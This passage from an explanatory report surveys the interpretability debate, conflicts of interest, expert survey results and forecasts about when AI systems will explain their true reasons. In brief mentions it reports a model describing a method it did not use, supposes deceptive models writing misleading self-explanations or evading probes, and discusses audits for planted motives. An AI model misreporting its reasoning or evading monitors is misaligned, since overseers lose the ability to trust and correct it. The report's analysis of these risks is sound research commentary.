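The proposal addresses a weakness of the AlphaZero study, in which grandmasters had to work out new ideas from the program's moves without any explanation. Users also don't need access to the model's weights. The proposal might reveal things that other methods miss if, as a hypothesis discussed by Barez and colleagues holds, models have information about their own workings that outsiders struggle to recover.

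But a model that patiently explains itself can still teach people something false. When asked how it adds, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1, which it didn't do. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach gives up completeness and is a poor choice for models that may be deceptive. For a cooperative model, researchers could check the explanations by testing whether they help people better predict its answers to new questions.

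### Disagreements about facts and priorities

Gao and Nanda's team disagree mostly about what the next researcher should work on, and less about the facts than the titles of their pieces suggest. Gao writes that fully understanding neural networks "might not even be possible", and Nanda's team can't rule out that it would become possible with enough time and money. Nanda's team wants results within about ten years and gives extra weight to the chance that very powerful AI arrives sooner. It considers full reverse-engineering one bet among several, and admits that it can't easily tell how many people are already working on it.

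Hendrycks and Hiscott disagree with Cammarata about whether networks have parts that people can understand and combine into an explanation of behaviour. Experiments could provide evidence either way. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument from complexity in AI Frontiers would look much weaker if descriptions of neurons allowed people to predict how a large model would act in unfamiliar situations, and stronger if the number of neurons involved in each decision kept growing faster than researchers could summarise them. Rudin would avoid the question for high-stakes decisions by using transparent models.

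The choice of priorities depends partly on how long partial methods will keep working as models improve, which is not yet known. Complete understanding may be unnecessary for safety if steering and probes remain reliable, but researchers may regret having neglected deeper work if models learn to evade these methods. Both sides currently rely on judgement, and neither has shown that its approach makes future models safer.

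### Experts with something to gain

Almost everyone in this debate benefits if others accept their view. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. Gao's main example of progress is his own team's work, though he says he speaks only for himself. Cammarata works for Goodfire, which sells tools for understanding AI and whose *on optimism for interpretability* rejects the idea that AI must be a black box. Nanda's team denies that it changed direction to prove its usefulness to Google, but research that helps with current models is also easier for a company to justify. Academics have interests too. Barez and five coauthors of the survey list an affiliation with the AI company Martian, and one author lists Anthropic.

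This means that a confident forecast from someone promoting a method deserves less weight than an experiment others can repeat, though it doesn't show that the researchers' arguments are wrong. Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. For example, Cammarata withdrew famous evidence for superposition, Nanda's team criticises its own year of work on sparse autoencoders, and Gao concedes that his goal may be unattainable. The most credible claim in the debate is therefore the admission, by people who spent years trying, that nobody is close to a complete explanation of a large model.

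Guesses about other researchers' motives are much less informative. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that mechanistic interpretability attracts people who like tidy explanations, and Nanda and colleagues say something similar about curiosity-driven research. Both may be right, but people's enjoyment of this research is not evidence that it will fail.

The experts' agreement is also less independent than it looks. Nanda's team used an experiment by Lindsey's team as its leading example and thanked Lindsey for comments on a draft. Gao thanked both Lindsey and Nanda for comments on his reply. Two leading laboratories retreated from the same goal within a year, but their judgements were not fully separate, because their researchers read the same results and discuss them with one another.

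## When researchers expect to know a model's reasons

Nobody is close to a complete explanation of a large model, but some researchers have estimated when the field will reach that goal or an easier one. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which appeared first as a preprint and then in a journal in October 2025. Most of the survey was about future AI capabilities, but two questions were about whether AI will explain itself correctly.

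### Expectations for 2028 and 2043

One question was whether users will be able to know the "true reasons" why a typical state-of-the-art system of 2028 made a particular choice. The system must describe its own decision-making correctly and in a way people can understand, but the decision itself can be wrong. A model that refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode, and told the applicant so, would pass. The question covers only two of the five requirements, that explanations be faithful and understandable.

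AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) puts the number of people who answered this question at 912. Their answers, as the journal article gives them, were:

| Chance that users will be able to know the true reasons in 2028 | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 26% |
| 10–40% | 35% |
| About even (40–60%) | 20% |
| 60–90% | 15% |
| Above 90% | 5% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. AI Impacts' own page has 5% in the top row, which must be a slip, since the total would then be only 80%.)

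About three in five therefore thought it unlikely. If each person meant the middle of the range they chose, the average probability was

(26 × 5% + 35 × 25% + 20 × 50% + 15 × 75% + 5 × 95%) ÷ 101 ≈ 36%.

The true average is below 50%. It could be as low as 25%, if everyone meant the bottom of their range, or as high as 47%, if everyone meant the top.

About 650 people also estimated how likely it was that at least some leading systems in 2043 "can be trusted to accurately explain their actions". The median answer rose only from "unlikely" for 2028 to about an even chance for 2043, despite the fifteen extra years. The 2043 question was also easier to satisfy, because a single trustworthy system would be enough, while the 2028 question concerned typical systems.

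The survey's respondents were more optimistic about explanations that only have to be plausible. One of the survey's 39 technical milestones was to explain a machine's moves, in any computer game it plays well, in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman", which a false explanation could also do. The combined forecast gave this at least an even chance of being feasible by 2033. The comparison is rough, because this milestone covers only games and would be met if a single well-funded laboratory could do it.

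### How much the answers are worth

Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They offered $50 for taking part, and 15% responded. They compared respondents with people who hadn't replied and found no sign of a strong bias, though researchers in industry and those with many citations were less likely to respond. A more serious limitation is that the respondents were experts in AI, not in forecasting. They also weren't necessarily experts in interpretability, so the results don't show what interpretability researchers expected.

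The form of the question may have made the answers too pessimistic. For AI that outperforms people at every task, half the survey's respondents estimated the probability for given years, and the other half estimated the year for given probabilities. The first group's forecast reached 50% after 34 years and the second group's after 17. Respondents to the question about 2028 also estimated a probability for a given year. If the same effect applies, researchers asked to name a year for correct explanations might have chosen an earlier one than these answers suggest.

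The wording is also ambiguous. Two people who agree about everything else could answer "likely" and "very unlikely" if the first imagined a model that usually explains itself correctly and the second imagined a guarantee for every decision. The question also covers only explanations that come from the AI itself. It isn't clear whether that would include true reasons that engineers worked out from a model's activations and passed on to the user.

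The answers are also three years old. In October 2023, researchers had not yet extracted millions of features from a large commercial model or traced the circuits behind its answers, and companies had not released models that write long chains of thought before answering. Opinions in this population can change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, its forecast of when AI will outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

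A newer panel seems to have left this subject out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of experts and experienced forecasters from May and June 2026, and lists the themes of the panel's recent rounds as robotics, economic effects, security and geopolitics, AI research and AI timelines. Interpretability isn't among them, so there is no obvious way to tell how the advances since 2023 have changed expert opinion about knowing a model's true reasons.

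### Individual forecasts

In April 2025 Amodei bet strongly that, if progress continued on its current course, interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years. This "MRI for AI", as Amodei calls it, would have a high chance of finding many kinds of fault, such as a tendency to lie or seek power, or weaknesses that let users get around safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix any problems, and scan it again.

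The essay also gives a much earlier date, 2027, for Anthropic's goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems." This date may not be a prediction, since people often set targets they don't expect to meet. Amodei worried that interpretability would come too late even if the bet proved right, because AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, at least three years before the earliest date in the bet. One of the essay's proposals was to restrict exports of AI chips to China. Amodei argued that if democracies had a lead of a year or two, they could use some of it to get interpretability working before building the most powerful systems.

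The meaning of the 2027 date changed as others repeated it. In May 2025, The Star's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* carried an AFP news agency report on the essay. In SpaceDaily's copy of the report, Amodei is optimistic that "the key to fully deciphering AI" will be found within two years, a far bigger claim than detecting most problems. Anh Nguyen, an associate professor at Auburn University, agrees in the same report that interpretability could be good enough by 2027 to reliably reveal a model's biases and harmful intentions. Nguyen's prediction is much closer to the essay's, and the word "could" makes it a statement about what is possible. Digital Watch then summarised the story under the headline *Researchers believe AI transparency is within reach by 2027*, although its text mentions only detecting biases or intentions "within a few years". Someone who read only the headline might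 expect to be able to follow a model's reasoning by 2027, which neither Amodei nor Nguyen had predicted.

Eric Ho, the chief executive of Goodfire, has the boldest forecast. The host of an undated Sequoia Capital interview, *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, credits him with predicting that researchers will have fully decoded neural networks by 2028. Ho has a commercial reason for optimism because Goodfire sells interpretability tools. So does Amodei, who wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a business advantage.

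| Who | When | What they predicted | By when | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Typical leading systems correctly explain their choices to users | 2028, about 36% likely | Not met: models often leave out what influenced them |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | At least some leading systems can be trusted to explain their actions | 2043, about even odds | Not met |
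| Amodei | April 2025 | A reliable "MRI" for faults in even very advanced AI | 2030–2035, a strong bet | Not met: audits find some faults and miss others |
| Anthropic, as a goal (Amodei) | April 2025 | Interpretability reliably detects most model problems | 2027 | Not met, and little time left |
| Nguyen (SpaceDaily) | May 2025 | Interpretability could reliably detect biases and harmful intentions | 2027 | Not met, and little time left |
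| Ho (Sequoia Capital) | Undated | Neural networks fully decoded | 2028 | Very far off |

### Three goals with different dates

These forecasts range from 2027 to 2043, but they concern three different goals: models that explain themselves correctly, tools that detect faults, and complete understanding. Reaching one doesn't guarantee the others. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loans, and auditors discover that it marks down applicants from certain postcodes. They have detected a fault, but an applicant refused last month still doesn't know whether the postcode decided that case. If the model gave every applicant its true reasons, that applicant would have an answer even if nobody understood the network. But the bank would need a way to check those reasons, since a false explanation can sound as plausible as a true one. Complete understanding would provide that check, though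 someone would still have to explain the result to the applicant in plain language.

A researcher can therefore consistently expect good fault detection in 2027, doubt that models will explain themselves correctly in 2028, and think complete understanding impossible.

*Detecting faults.* Anthropic and Nguyen's date, "by 2027", is less than four weeks away if it means before the year begins, and about thirteen months away if it means by the end of the year. Success looks unlikely either way, because internal tools still miss planted motives in most attempts and Anthropic doesn't yet rely on its monitors as the main defence. The company's interpretability team now favours research that can help with safety by about mid-2028.

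The essay doesn't define "reliably" or "most", so it would be hard to tell whether the goal had been met. Nobody knows how many faults a model has, so auditors who find six can't tell whether they have found most of them. Researchers can count only the faults they planted themselves. For a fairer test of Amodei's longer bet, researchers would decide in advance which planted faults count, who plants them and what share the tools must find.

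*Correct self-explanation.* The survey's 36% for 2028 now looks somewhat high, at least for explanations that people could rely on in every case. Only two years remain, models' explanations still omit influences that researchers deliberately planted, and the newest models write down less of their reasoning. Training has improved models' reports about themselves in experiments where the researchers already knew the truth. If that carries over to ordinary decisions, models might usually be right about their main reasons by 2028, which would meet a weaker version of the goal.

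*Complete understanding.* Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that leading companies still don't know exactly how their models think. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article on the reaction to Cammarata's argument that neurons are mostly readable. In the article, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Chris Potts of Stanford University calls Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and says it doesn't make the underlying problems easier.

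Hilton's figure is informal, and there is no agreed unit for understanding, but it gives an idea of what Ho's forecast would require. Going from 0.01% to 100% takes a little over 13 doublings. To finish by the end of 2028, researchers would have to double their understanding about every eight weeks. If they doubled it every year, they would finish around 2040, provided the models stayed the same. Other measures give very different starting points. The 30 million features Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet are about 3% of the billion concepts that Amodei suspects are in even a small model, though naming a concept is much easier than explaining how the model uses it.

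### Automation and growing models

The best reason to expect earlier dates is that AI can do more of the work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the shortage of human labour the field's most pressing challenge. If a researcher needed ten minutes to examine and name one feature, 30 million features would take 5 million hours, or about 2,500 people working for a year. Many copies of a language model can do this in parallel, and AI agents already write and test descriptions of neurons. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits and wrote that Anthropic was working on ways to find them automatically. Interpretability experiments also take place entirely on computers, so AI would presumably learn to run them well before it could replace a large share of office workers.

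More people are working on the problem too. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before, and suggests there could be 300 to 500 a year by 2027. The counts measure effort, and the projection is based on a very short period of growth.

The work that people still have to do limits how much automation can speed up research. If naming features takes 80% of researchers' time and AI reduces this to nothing, research goes five times as fast, and any further speedup has to come from the other 20%. Deciding whether an explanation is right will probably be in that 20%, because automatic scores can rate features from random networks as highly as features from trained ones. A deceptive model might also write misleading explanations of itself or of similar models,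 and people couldn't check millions of explanations by hand.

The main reason to expect later dates is that models keep growing. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the field's central open question is whether methods that work on small systems and narrow behaviours can scale to the most advanced models. Even rapid progress may not be enough. Suppose researchers can explain 3% of the concepts in a leading model. If the number they can explain doubles each year while the number in the newest model triples, then after three years they can explain eight times as many concepts, but only about 0.9% of those in the newest model.

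Most of the forecasts concern whichever models are the most advanced at the time. A perfect explanation of Claude 3 Sonnet in 2028 would be a major advance, but it wouldn't satisfy the survey's question, which is about typical state-of-the-art systems of that year. A forecast about a fixed model, such as GPT-2, could come true much earlier.

Companies' choices could also change the dates. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* suggests that designing models to be readable may be more practical than explaining finished ones, if the loss of ability is small. Developers who accepted that loss could get correct explanations sooner, without any new discovery. But two leading laboratories have turned away from complete understanding as a goal, which makes a date like Ho's even less likely. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) still treats complete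 understanding of highly capable systems as a central long-term goal, but sets no date for it.

### What the record of AI forecasts can tell us

Experts' forecasts about AI change quickly and have sometimes been badly wrong. Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, and the expected dates moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. But of the 18 tasks that had also appeared in a 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. Dates that move this much are only rough estimates.

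One forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* was much too low. The median expert expected the best score on a test of difficult programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems. By contrast, the combined forecast in AI Futures Project's survey for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, though too low on companies' revenue, according to its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

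The forecasts that turned out too low concerned abilities and revenue, so they do not show that researchers will also understand models sooner than experts expect. Companies have strong incentives to increase abilities and revenue, and abilities tend to improve with more computation. A model can become much better at mathematics without its reasons becoming any easier to read. Researchers can also use benchmarks to see immediately when a model has improved, but they still disagree about how to evaluate an explanation.

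Anthropic will probably miss its 2027 goal, and Nguyen's prediction for the same year looks too optimistic. If AI keeps improving faster than experts expect, interpretability researchers will have better automated help but also harder models to explain, and nobody has yet measured which effect is larger.
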